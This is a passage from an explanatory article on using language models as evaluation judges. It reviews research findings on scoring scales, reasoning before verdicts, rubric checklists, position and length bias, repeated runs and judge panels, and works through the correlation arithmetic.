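Weighting raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation but lowered its Kendall correlation from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues blame the ties that whole-number scores produce, since a tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. The usual version of Kendall's correlation also adjusts for ties in the denominator:

correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / √(pairs the judge doesn't tie × pairs people don't tie)

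Suppose people rank 16 summaries without ties, which makes 120 pairs. A judge using expected scores orders 84 pairs as people do and 36 the other way, for a correlation of 48 / 120, or 0.40. The same judge using whole numbers gives four 2s, eight 3s and four 4s, which tie 40 of the pairs. Suppose the expected scores had ordered 22 of those 40 correctly and 18 incorrectly. The whole-number judge now has 62 pairs right and 18 wrong:

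(62 − 18) / √(80 × 120) ≈ 0.45

The correlation has gone up even though the judge no longer orders a third of the pairs, which it had ordered correctly slightly more than half the time. The lower Kendall figure is therefore weak evidence against weighting. A researcher who needs a full ranking loses information by using whole numbers, but the ties may not matter to someone who only wants to find clear differences.

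### Asking for analysis or an explanation

Chiang and Lee ran similar tests with a 2023 version of ChatGPT, averaging 20 replies for each rating. They also varied what the model had to write. These are the Pearson correlations on SummEval:

| What the prompt asks for | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Score only, with evaluation steps (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
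| A free reply containing a score | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| A score, then an explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| An analysis, then a score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Evaluation steps helped on three criteria and hurt on fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference to naturalness, coherence or engagingness. They lowered the correlation for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.311, but raised it slightly, from 0.666 to 0.685, when Chiang and Lee calculated the correlation within each conversation and then averaged.

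Asking for reasoning before the verdict helped much more. For coherence, the reasoning prompt reached 0.635, compared with 0.450 for G-Eval's prompt. This comparison understates the effect because the reasoning prompt lacked the evaluation steps in G-Eval's prompt. A score-only prompt without those steps reached 0.344.

Asking for analysis before the score also made the results less sensitive to other changes in the prompt. When Chiang and Lee added an instruction to act as a human annotator, G-Eval's correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.308. When the model wrote its analysis first, the correlation fell only from 0.635 to 0.589. They used fewer samples in this test, which may account for part of both drops.

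The improvement from explaining a score afterwards is harder to understand. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation it hasn't written yet can't affect the score. Chiang and Lee suggest, but didn't test, that a model told to explain its score will pick one that is easier to justify, and that such scores tend to be closer to human ratings.

The wording of the request may be a simpler explanation for the gain on consistency and fluency, though not for the gain on coherence and relevance. The free-reply prompt dropped the "score only" instruction and asked, for example, how coherent the summary was. ChatGPT still mostly replied with just a number, yet results on consistency and fluency improved as much as they did when the prompt asked for an explanation. Whatever caused the gain, an explanation written after the score isn't a record of how the judge reached that score.

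### When reasoning narrows the scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that reasoning often made judges worse. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers with a labelled winner, and on 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which all the human voters agreed. In the pointwise tests, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score counted as its choice. The judge got half credit for a tie.

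The expected score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format and dataset. Most of the advantage comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o judged RewardBench pairs without reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 17% of them, and its expected scores picked the right winner in 72% of those ties. A tie earns half credit, so breaking these ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, to accuracy. The actual gain was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. A more elaborate formula, which lowers an answer's score when the judge assigns some probability to much lower scores, reached only 88.4%.

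Reasoning before the verdict had little effect on GPT-4o's pointwise scores but clearly hurt the small judges. These are the accuracies using expected scores:

| Judge | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 62.6% | 74.0% |
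| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 81.6% |

Wang and colleagues explain the harm by measuring how widely each judge spread its probability over the scores. On MT-Bench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged 0.93 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.33 points with it. With so little spread, the expected score is again close to a whole number and loses much of the information that would break ties.

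Narrowing can't be the whole explanation, though. On RewardBench, reasoning narrowed GPT-4o's distribution more than Llama's, yet GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed while Llama's fell by 6.6 points. GPT-4o's analyses, unlike Llama's, were probably good enough to make up for the lost information.

This result is compatible with Chiang and Lee's because the two teams collected scores differently. Wang and colleagues had the judge write one analysis of each answer, with randomness at its lowest setting. Chiang and Lee averaged the scores from 20 replies, each with its own analysis. Suppose a judge's analyses lead to a score of 5 a quarter of the time, 6 half the time and 7 a quarter of the time. One analysis gives a 5, 6 or 7, while the average of 20 scores usually falls within about 0.16 of 6.

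Reasoning is therefore most likely to help pointwise scoring when the judge is strong or when the user can average several replies. A small judge that replies only once should probably score without reasoning first, and the user should read its probabilities. This account has not been tested directly, because neither team tried a small judge with 20 analyses per answer. The tasks also differed, since Chiang and Lee measured single qualities of summaries and Wang and colleagues measured overall preference.

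Reasoning was more useful when small judges compared two answers directly. Without reasoning, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, worse than guessing, and Llama's fell from 80.0% to 76.5%. For GPT-4o, removing reasoning lowered accuracy on MT-Bench by 1.4 points but raised it on RewardBench by 1.9. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that weaker judges often became much less consistent on hard cases when they gave no explanation, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved. These results support MT-Bench's practice of asking for a comparison before the verdict, especially with a weaker judge.

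### The grading scale

G-Eval scored the coherence of SummEval summaries from 1 to 5, while MT-Bench graded answers from 1 to 10. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges rate the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six datasets, including SummEval and MT-Bench, with 25 from each. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average judge score with the intraclass correlation. Unlike a rank correlation, it also falls if one side's scores are consistently higher.

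| Scale | All six datasets | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, which had the highest agreement overall, but the evidence for using it on open-ended text is weak. On MT-Bench, the 0–10 scale had the highest agreement, at 0.570. With only 25 items, a rough 95% interval around that figure runs from 0.24 to 0.78. Comparing scales on the same items is more precise than this interval suggests, but the differences could still be due to chance. Raters could also give fractions on every scale, so the study doesn't show how well a judge limited to whole numbers from 0 to 5 would do.

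The clearer finding is that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable, so a 7 out of 10 in one evaluation can't be treated as a 3.5 out of 5 in another. Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. Agreement averaged 0.96 on a set of moral dilemmas but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B reached 0.48. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.

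A finer scale adds little when the score is already an average. When Wang and colleagues replaced their nine-point scale with a 99-point one, the accuracy of Llama's expected scores on RewardBench stayed at 79.3%, and GPT-4o's fell from 88.0% to 86.7%.

Forcing the judge to pick a winner gave the best results in direct comparisons. Llama's accuracy on MT-Bench was 80.0% with two options, 78.1% with a tie option added and 77.1% with five degrees of preference. But the experiment included only comparisons with a unanimous human verdict, which gave the forced choice an advantage. The result doesn't justify removing the tie option when some answers are equally good.

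### Judges with built-in reasoning

Many newer models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, even if the judging prompt doesn't ask for one. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect by running the same Qwen3 models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) with reasoning on and off. Reasoning improved verdicts most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made verdicts worse. In some of the failures, the longer analysis included considerations irrelevant to the question.

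*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) is more favourable to reasoning. On a multilingual version of RewardBench, judges scored 84.45 with reasoning and 75.57 without it. Better prompts, including ones with rubrics or worked examples, didn't close the gap between the two kinds of judge on the tasks tested. However, many RewardBench pairs include one answer with a definite error, so these results are weak evidence that reasoning helps a judge compare two competent travel posts.

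Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, came closer to that case with 1,800 pairs of creative texts. They removed texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so the remaining pairs differed mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing. On the English pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48.1%, while the best judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no built-in reasoning, scored 68.7%.

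Ying and colleagues report almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because they list DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini as standard models, although both reason before answering. They also compared different models instead of switching reasoning on and off in the same model. Their results show that reasoning doesn't guarantee good literary judgment, but they don't show whether it helps or hurts.

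In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test on pairs of stories from Reddit, using readers' upvotes to decide which story in each pair was better. Models trained to predict the winner directly were right about 78% of the time, compared with 72% for models trained to write an analysis first. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. The trained judges that wrote an analysis had learned to copy explanations written by GPT-4.1 and gave one reply at temperature 0, so they may have had the same problem as Wang and colleagues' small judges, which relied on a single analysis.

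Other researchers reward a judge for reaching the right verdict and let it develop its own reasoning. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge this way. It beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 by 2.79% and did particularly well on cases that needed deep reasoning. *J1* (2025) reports that its judges beat DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without a checkable answer but did worse than it on tasks with one. During training, they learned to outline criteria and write their own reference answers.

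This approach looks more promising than copying explanations, but the results vary. Ying and colleagues tested three judges from one family, all trained to reason before scoring. The judges scored 81.8%, 62.5% and 56.8% on the English creative texts, but the paper's abstract gives only the 81.8%. A conventional reward model, which gives a score without written reasoning, reached 62.6%, about the same as the second-best judge.

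### Splitting a rubric into yes-or-no items

As in *MultiChallenge*, a judge can answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving one overall score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a broad move toward this approach. One example is HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by physicians.

Benchmarks differ in how they turn a checklist into a score. *Prosa* (2026), which evaluates chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, uses the percentage of all checklist items that a model's answers meet, so a question with 12 items counts three times as much as a question with four. WildBench, an earlier benchmark, also shows the judge a checklist but asks for one grade from 1 to 10.

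*ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested whether to let judges give partial credit on individual items when grading long research reports. It measured agreement with people using macro F1, which averages a judge's accuracy across verdicts so that common ones don't dominate. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was added as a third. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity, but a third option also makes chance agreement less likely. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. That difference could account for much of the drop in agreement.

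*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared giving the judge a single rubric to apply all at once with breaking that rubric into smaller weighted criteria. On 235 school essays, the smaller criteria increased the average distance between the judge's scores and experts' scores for all five judges. GPT-4o's error rose from 0.119 to 0.155. A language model had written the smaller criteria, and the researchers had set their weights using artificial examples, so criteria written by a person might do better.

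Yes-or-no items worked better on biology answers, where experts had already listed up to 22 points to look for. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155 when it checked one point at a time, and two other small models also improved. But the stronger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole rubric. The test used only 48 answers, so most of these differences are uncertain. Dev and colleagues tested no models with built-in reasoning.

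The content of the checks in a judge's prompt can matter more than their format. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested six handwritten checks on reports that were either correct or had known flaws. The judge caught every flaw and passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports, whether the checks appeared as a yes-or-no list, a paragraph or separate 1–5 scores. When a model wrote the list of checks, judges passed no more than 4.2% of the correct reports.

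The scoring rule made the bad checks more damaging because a report had to pass every check. As with *Hy-MultiTurn*'s strict score, small failure rates compound: if 12 independent checks each pass a good report 77% of the time, only about 4% of good reports will pass all 12. Averaging the items would be more lenient, but a report with a serious failure could then still score well by passing minor checks.

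Having no checks caused the opposite problem. When asked only whether a report was acceptable, the judges passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of the reports that had missed a finding. The prompt contained no instruction to check for completeness.

### Choices for open-ended text

A developer scoring the two Hawaii posts for engagement should start with a clear definition of engagement and can treat generated steps as optional, since a definition helped more in Liu and colleagues' tests. If the judge provides probabilities, using the expected score reduces ties with little extra computation. Averaging several replies takes more computation but makes it safer to let the judge reason before its verdict.

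For creative quality, the evidence doesn't justify having the judge reason at length by default. The effect of reasoning depends on the judge and the task, so it is worth testing the judge with and without it against a sample of human judgments. Keeping the same scale throughout probably matters more than whether that scale has 5 or 10 points.

A developer can also combine formats. For MT-Bench's follow-up question, the judge could first answer the yes-or-no question "Does every sentence start with A?" and then separately score how enjoyable the rewritten post is or compare it directly with another answer on that quality.

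## Repeated runs and swapped order

An LLM judge can change its verdict on the same texts. It may write a different analysis when a developer reruns the same prompt, favour whichever answer comes first, or change its verdict after a small change in the prompt's wording. A different judge model may also choose the other text. Each effect needs its own remedy, but many experiments don't separate them.

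### Swapping two similar answers

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias in 2023 by having GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice. Three judges then compared each pair of answers in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
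| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

This is a hard test because two answers from the same model are usually about equally good. Suppose a judge adds half a point out of ten to whichever answer comes first. An answer that is two points better still wins in either order, but if the answers are only 0.2 points apart, the first one wins both times. Even a slight bias can decide many of these comparisons. Zheng and colleagues note that people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart either. When the two answers were identical, the judges always declared a tie.

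The effect shrank as the gap in quality between the answers grew. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with another model's, it gave the same verdict in both orders 67.5% of the time for Claude-v1, 73.8% for Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% for the much weaker LLaMA-13B. The 65% figure is therefore close to a worst case for GPT-4.

Consistency also depended on the type of question. Verdicts were consistent for 86% of mathematics and coding comparisons, but only 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. Zheng and colleagues don't say which judge produced these figures. The percentages suggest about 50 comparisons per category, so they probably cover more than the ten similar pairs in each. The categories may differ because a mathematics answer contains a result to check, while order can more easily affect a choice between two travel posts. Consistent verdicts in mathematics weren't necessarily accurate,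 though, since the judges were often confidently wrong.

Some of Claude-v1's apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first. For GPT-4, the instruction to ignore the order seems to have made little difference. A shorter prompt that omitted both this instruction and the request for an explanation lowered its consistency only from 65.0% to 62.5%, or two questions out of 80.

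Adding worked examples to the prompt helped more. Zheng and colleagues used three sample judgments, one for each possible verdict, and GPT-4's consistency rose to 77.5%. Its remaining inconsistent verdicts favored the first and second positions almost equally often. However, GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as before, and each call cost four times as much.

One possible explanation is that the examples, which included a tie, led GPT-4 to declare more ties. Calling a pair a tie in both orders counts as consistent. But MT-Bench treats contradictory verdicts as a tie, so replacing them with two tie verdicts would not change the pair's final result.

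### Repeatable but biased judges

*Reliability without Validity* measured position bias on ordinary MT-Bench comparisons in 2026. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the answer shown first. A bias of 0.10 means the first answer wins 60% or 40% of the time. Across 21 judges, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

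Large models generally did better than small ones, but a newer model wasn't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o, which is two years older. These five judges show how bias relates to two other measures:

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
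| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 9.5% | 0.004 |

Test-retest reliability here is Krippendorff's alpha across three to five runs at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost perfectly consistent across runs but had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

A judge can have perfect test-retest reliability and still favor the first answer. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It prefers the same answer both times in 70 pairs, and picks whichever answer comes first in the other 30. The 70 consistent pairs give 70 wins to each position, and the other 30 give 60 wins to the first position. The first answer therefore wins 130 of 200 verdicts, or 65%, for a bias of 0.15. If the judge gives the same 200 verdicts the next day, its test-retest reliability is perfect.

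Kimi K2.5 has the opposite combination. It changed its verdict after 9.5% of swaps, but its position bias was close to zero, so the changes must have favoured each position about equally. The swap may not have caused all of them, because Kimi also varied more between identical runs. A judge with low position bias can still be unreliable on a particular pair.

The published bias figures may be too high. In the example, the bias of 0.15 is half of the 30% of pairs that changed after a swap. Leaving ties aside, the bias can't be more than half of that share, because every consistent pair gives one win to each position. Yet the biases of Qwen 3 8B and both Gemini models in the table are slightly larger than the share of pairs that changed. The paper may have reported the gap between the two positions' win rates, which is twice the bias. In that case, Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in about 60%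 of its verdicts rather than 69%. Ties could also have distorted the figures.

The 2026 results can't be compared directly with the 65% from 2023, because ordinary MT-Bench comparisons include many unequal pairs. On JudgeBench, whose pairs are harder to judge, swapping the order changed 17.3% of verdicts on average, compared with 9.9% on MT-Bench. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it changed only about 2% of verdicts on JudgeBench.

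### Asking the same judge again

Judges look much less repeatable at higher temperatures. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. Qwen3-32B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, but it gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of comparisons. Its alpha was 0.563, while Llama 3.1 70B's was 0.265.

Qwen3-32B is a larger relative of Qwen 3 8B, the judge with an alpha of 0.992. The settings probably explain much of the gap. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a higher temperature and ran the larger model as a reasoning model, so its reasoning could differ from run to run.

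Lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts more consistent, but doesn't increase its confidence in them. If a judge assigns a 55% probability to the family's Hawaii post and 45% to the hiker's, it will choose the family's post nearly every time at temperature 0. A developer who sees ten identical verdicts could mistake a near tie for a clear win.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared ways of dealing with the variation on a test of whether summaries are factually consistent with their articles. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Turning off random sampling lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. They conclude that removing the variation hurts performance, but the benefit of voting is clearer than these losses, which are no larger than the typical difference between runs.

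In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, but on another eight, more than 20% of its verdicts went against the majority. GPT-4.1-mini's results were similar. Verdicts on coding, writing and reasoning questions tended to be the least stable.

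The 13.6% combines sampling noise with any effect of answer order, because Yagubyan also shuffled the answers between runs. A judge that always picked the first answer would split its votes about 25 to 25, even with no randomness in its replies. At temperature 0, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the rest to technical variation in OpenAI's service, such as rounding differences. If the order was still random in those runs, position bias could also explain it. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini's votes still split evenly at temperature 0, as they might if it always chose the same position.

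Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers labelled A. Yagubyan acknowledges that it may have been favouring its own writing, which the study can't separate from a preference for whichever answer came first.

The answers in each pair were deliberately close, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. A single score typically fell within about 1.2 points of the judge's average for that answer, so an 8 for one answer and a 9 for the other, from one run each, is weak evidence of a difference. When answers are this similar, the winner of a direct comparison may also mean little.

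Yagubyan drew random subsets of the 50 runs to find out how many votes a developer needs. One run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90% and 11 runs 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs didn't reach 95%.

These numbers follow from the arithmetic of majority voting. If a judge prefers one answer in 90% of its runs, a majority of three runs picks that answer 97% of the time. If it prefers one in only 60% of its runs, a majority of 11 picks it just 75% of the time. More runs would eventually identify the slight favourite, but reporting the pair as too close to call may be more useful. Even a 50-run majority shows only which answer the judge usually prefers, and that preference may be wrong.

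### Rewording the prompt or the answer

Yagubyan tested a second prompt that asked for the same judgment in different words. Over 20 runs with each prompt, the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases (ten questions for each of the two judges). Some of these changes may be sampling noise, because two batches of runs with the same prompt could also produce different majorities on a close question. The effect of the wording alone is therefore probably smaller than 25%, but the study did not compare such batches to measure the noise.

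Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that changing the prompt had a larger effect on a simpler task. GPT-4 had to decide whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. With only basic instructions, its kappa with human annotators was 0.518. Adding examples raised the kappa to 0.627, and also telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised it to 0.725. Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had been drawing on its own background knowledge instead of comparing the two answers.

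The same instruction not to overthink made GPT-3.5 much worse. A prompt that improves one judge can harm another, so a developer who switches models needs to test the prompt again.

A judge can also react to changes in an answer that shouldn't affect its quality. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from RAND, a US research organisation, that tests for this. The tool makes identical copies of texts with known scores, along with paraphrases and versions with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation. It then checks whether the judge still gives the expected score.

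In a first trial with four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout did more damage than changes in wording. On school essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrased essays and 35% to 52.5% of those with altered layouts. But they did so for only 37.5% of the identical copies, so the layout can't be the main reason for the low figures.

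The test measures accuracy as well as stability, so a judge that always scores essays one point too low would fail every version, even though the layout has no effect on its scores. For identical copies, the judges' scores were off by an average of 0.4 to 1.1 points, so many of the failing scores were only slightly wrong.

The evidence for a layout effect is somewhat better on HarmBench, a collection of harmful and harmless replies. The judges were right on 68% of identical copies and 50% to 62% of those with altered layouts. But on a third benchmark, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more than changing the layout did. Most tests used only about ten texts, so one different verdict could change a judge's result by ten percentage points. The tool is more useful than these first results, because developers can run it on larger samples of their own texts. They should compare the judge's score for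 each altered version with its score for the original as well as with the expected score.

### Changing the judge

Two models can still disagree after repeating a comparison many times. After 50 votes each, Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers tied and GPT-4o-mini picked a winner.

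Zheng and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. On MT-Bench's opening questions, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 agreed 63% of the time with ties included, but 94% of the time when both picked a winner. They mostly disagreed about whether there was a winner, partly because of Claude's position bias.

The 94% is also higher than the 85% agreement between either judge and people on the same measure. The two figures don't cover identical comparisons, but the difference suggests that the models share something that people don't. If so, agreement from a second model is weaker evidence that a verdict is right than agreement from a person.

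### What averaging, swapping and panels remove

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs in the same order | Sampling noise | Effects of order, wording and judge model |
| Equal numbers of runs in each order | A steady advantage for one position | Effects of wording and judge model |
| Several versions of the prompt | Quirks of one wording | Effects of the judge model |
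| A panel of different models | Errors specific to one model | Errors that the models share |

Suppose a judge prefers the family's Hawaii post in 80% of runs when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Running the comparison 50 times with the family's post first would almost certainly give it a large majority, and the result would look very reliable. Five runs in each order would give a better estimate with only ten runs in total. On average, the family's post would win about 60% of them.

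Under MT-Bench's rule, this pair would probably be a tie, since the usual verdict changes with the order. That is reasonable for one close pair, but averaging keeps more information about how strongly the judge favors one post, which helps when a developer combines results from many questions.

A verdict can also change after a swap because of sampling noise. If a judge prefers the family's post in 80% of runs in either order, it has no position bias, but two runs, one in each order, will still disagree 32% of the time. To tell the two effects apart, a developer has to repeat each order several times and check whether the verdicts vary more between orders than within them.

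In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these problems by training judges on examples that vary answer order, length and formatting, and by rewarding them for consistent results when scoring and comparing the same answers. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with one set of human labels from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the training stage aimed at such biases, agreement still reached 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the other training.

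A panel combines the verdicts of several models. Verga and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as an alternative to GPT-4, using three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. The panel also cost about one-seventh as much.

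The panel was only slightly better than its best member on two of the datasets, and slightly worse than Haiku on the third. Its main advantage was that the researchers didn't need to know in advance which model would do best. Part of the panel's lead over GPT-4 on the first dataset came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink closed most of the gap.

Verga and colleagues also used the panel to rank chatbots on difficult Chatbot Arena prompts. The panel's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.778 with the public leaderboard, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4's. These figures are consistent with a test of nine chatbots, which form 36 pairs. If there were nine, the panel matched the leaderboard on the order of only two more pairs than GPT-4 did, which is weak evidence that panels judge open-ended answers better.

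A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three are instead wrong on the same 10% of comparisons, perhaps because they all prefer confident writing, and their other errors are independent, the majority is right only 87% of the time. Adding more judges with the same weakness could not raise this above 90%, because they would all be wrong on that same 10%.

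*SLR-Eval* (2026) shows that a panel of judges may add little. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can find and fix flaws in software design proposals, and judges check each response against a list of specific criteria. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judge every criterion three times, giving nine verdicts. On a sample of 852 judgments, a single verdict agreed with one human reviewer 91.3% of the time and with another 88.5%. Taking the majority of all nine raised these figures by only about one percentage point, to 92.4% and 89.7%.

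Disagreement between the reviewers limits both figures. On the 763 judgments where the reviewers agreed, the panel matched them 95.8% of the time. The other figures imply that a single verdict did so about 94.6% of the time. If the nine verdicts had made independent errors at that rate, their majority would have been wrong about once in 20,000 judgments, but it disagreed with both reviewers about once in 24.

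Using nine verdicts therefore removed less than a quarter of the errors. In most of the remaining cases, the judges probably misread the response or the criterion in the same way, though the reviewers may sometimes have been wrong. Three runs of one model are especially likely to repeat a mistake. *SLR-Eval* doesn't report how much of the gain came from repeating runs and how much from using different models.

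*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the independence of judges' errors as a separate part of reliability, measuring how strongly the errors are correlated and how much a jury gains by combining verdicts. Calculating the correlation requires labels from outside the panel. Without them, a developer who sees nine matching verdicts on the Hawaii posts can't tell whether the judges have recognised the better post or share a bias.

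## Length, style and authorship

Several judges can agree on the wrong verdict if they all respond to the same irrelevant feature of an answer, such as its length, its formatting or the model that wrote it. These biases are hard to measure because each feature often accompanies real quality. A longer answer may be more complete, headings may make it easier to read, and a strong model may write better answers. To show a bias, an experiment has to change the feature while holding quality constant, or measure quality separately.

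### Padded answers

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases (21 of 23), while GPT-4 did so in 8.7% (2 of 23).

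A judge that detects such obvious repetition might still favour subtler padding. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five newer judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that favours length would pick the longer answer in both tests, while one that responds only to content would pick it only in the second.

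All five judges picked the complete answer in at least 88% of the second set. On the padded answers they differed. The score below is the share of pairs that the longer answer won minus the share that the shorter one won:

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

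Claude's score means the shorter answer won only six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance. Llama's score is a difference of 22 pairs, which is much less likely to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, so the two Gemini judges may have been responding partly to a familiar style.

### A correlation near zero

On ordinary MT-Bench answers, *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias. For each of its 21 judges, it calculated the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The highest correlation was 0.010. The paper concludes that length bias is a much smaller practical concern than it was in 2023, but warns that it used only one prompt and one measure.

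A correlation between answer length and a judge's scores can't separate bias from quality. Even an unbiased judge will show a positive correlation if the longer answers in a collection are better. A judge that favours length may show none if the longer answers are worse, because the two effects cancel out. A single figure can also hide differences between questions, with the judge rewarding length on some and penalising it on others. A prompt that puts more weight on detail could produce a different result.

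The figures are also surprisingly low. With 2,391 comparisons, a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 by chance. These judges should also show some real correlation, because the surface form of two MT-Bench answers often predicts which one people chose, and the judges mostly agreed with the human votes.

A mistake in the calculation could explain this result. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. If the researchers didn't reverse the length difference when they swapped the answers, the two orders would cancel out and every judge would score close to zero. The paper doesn't describe this step, so this is only a guess, but the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

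### Length in summaries and speech

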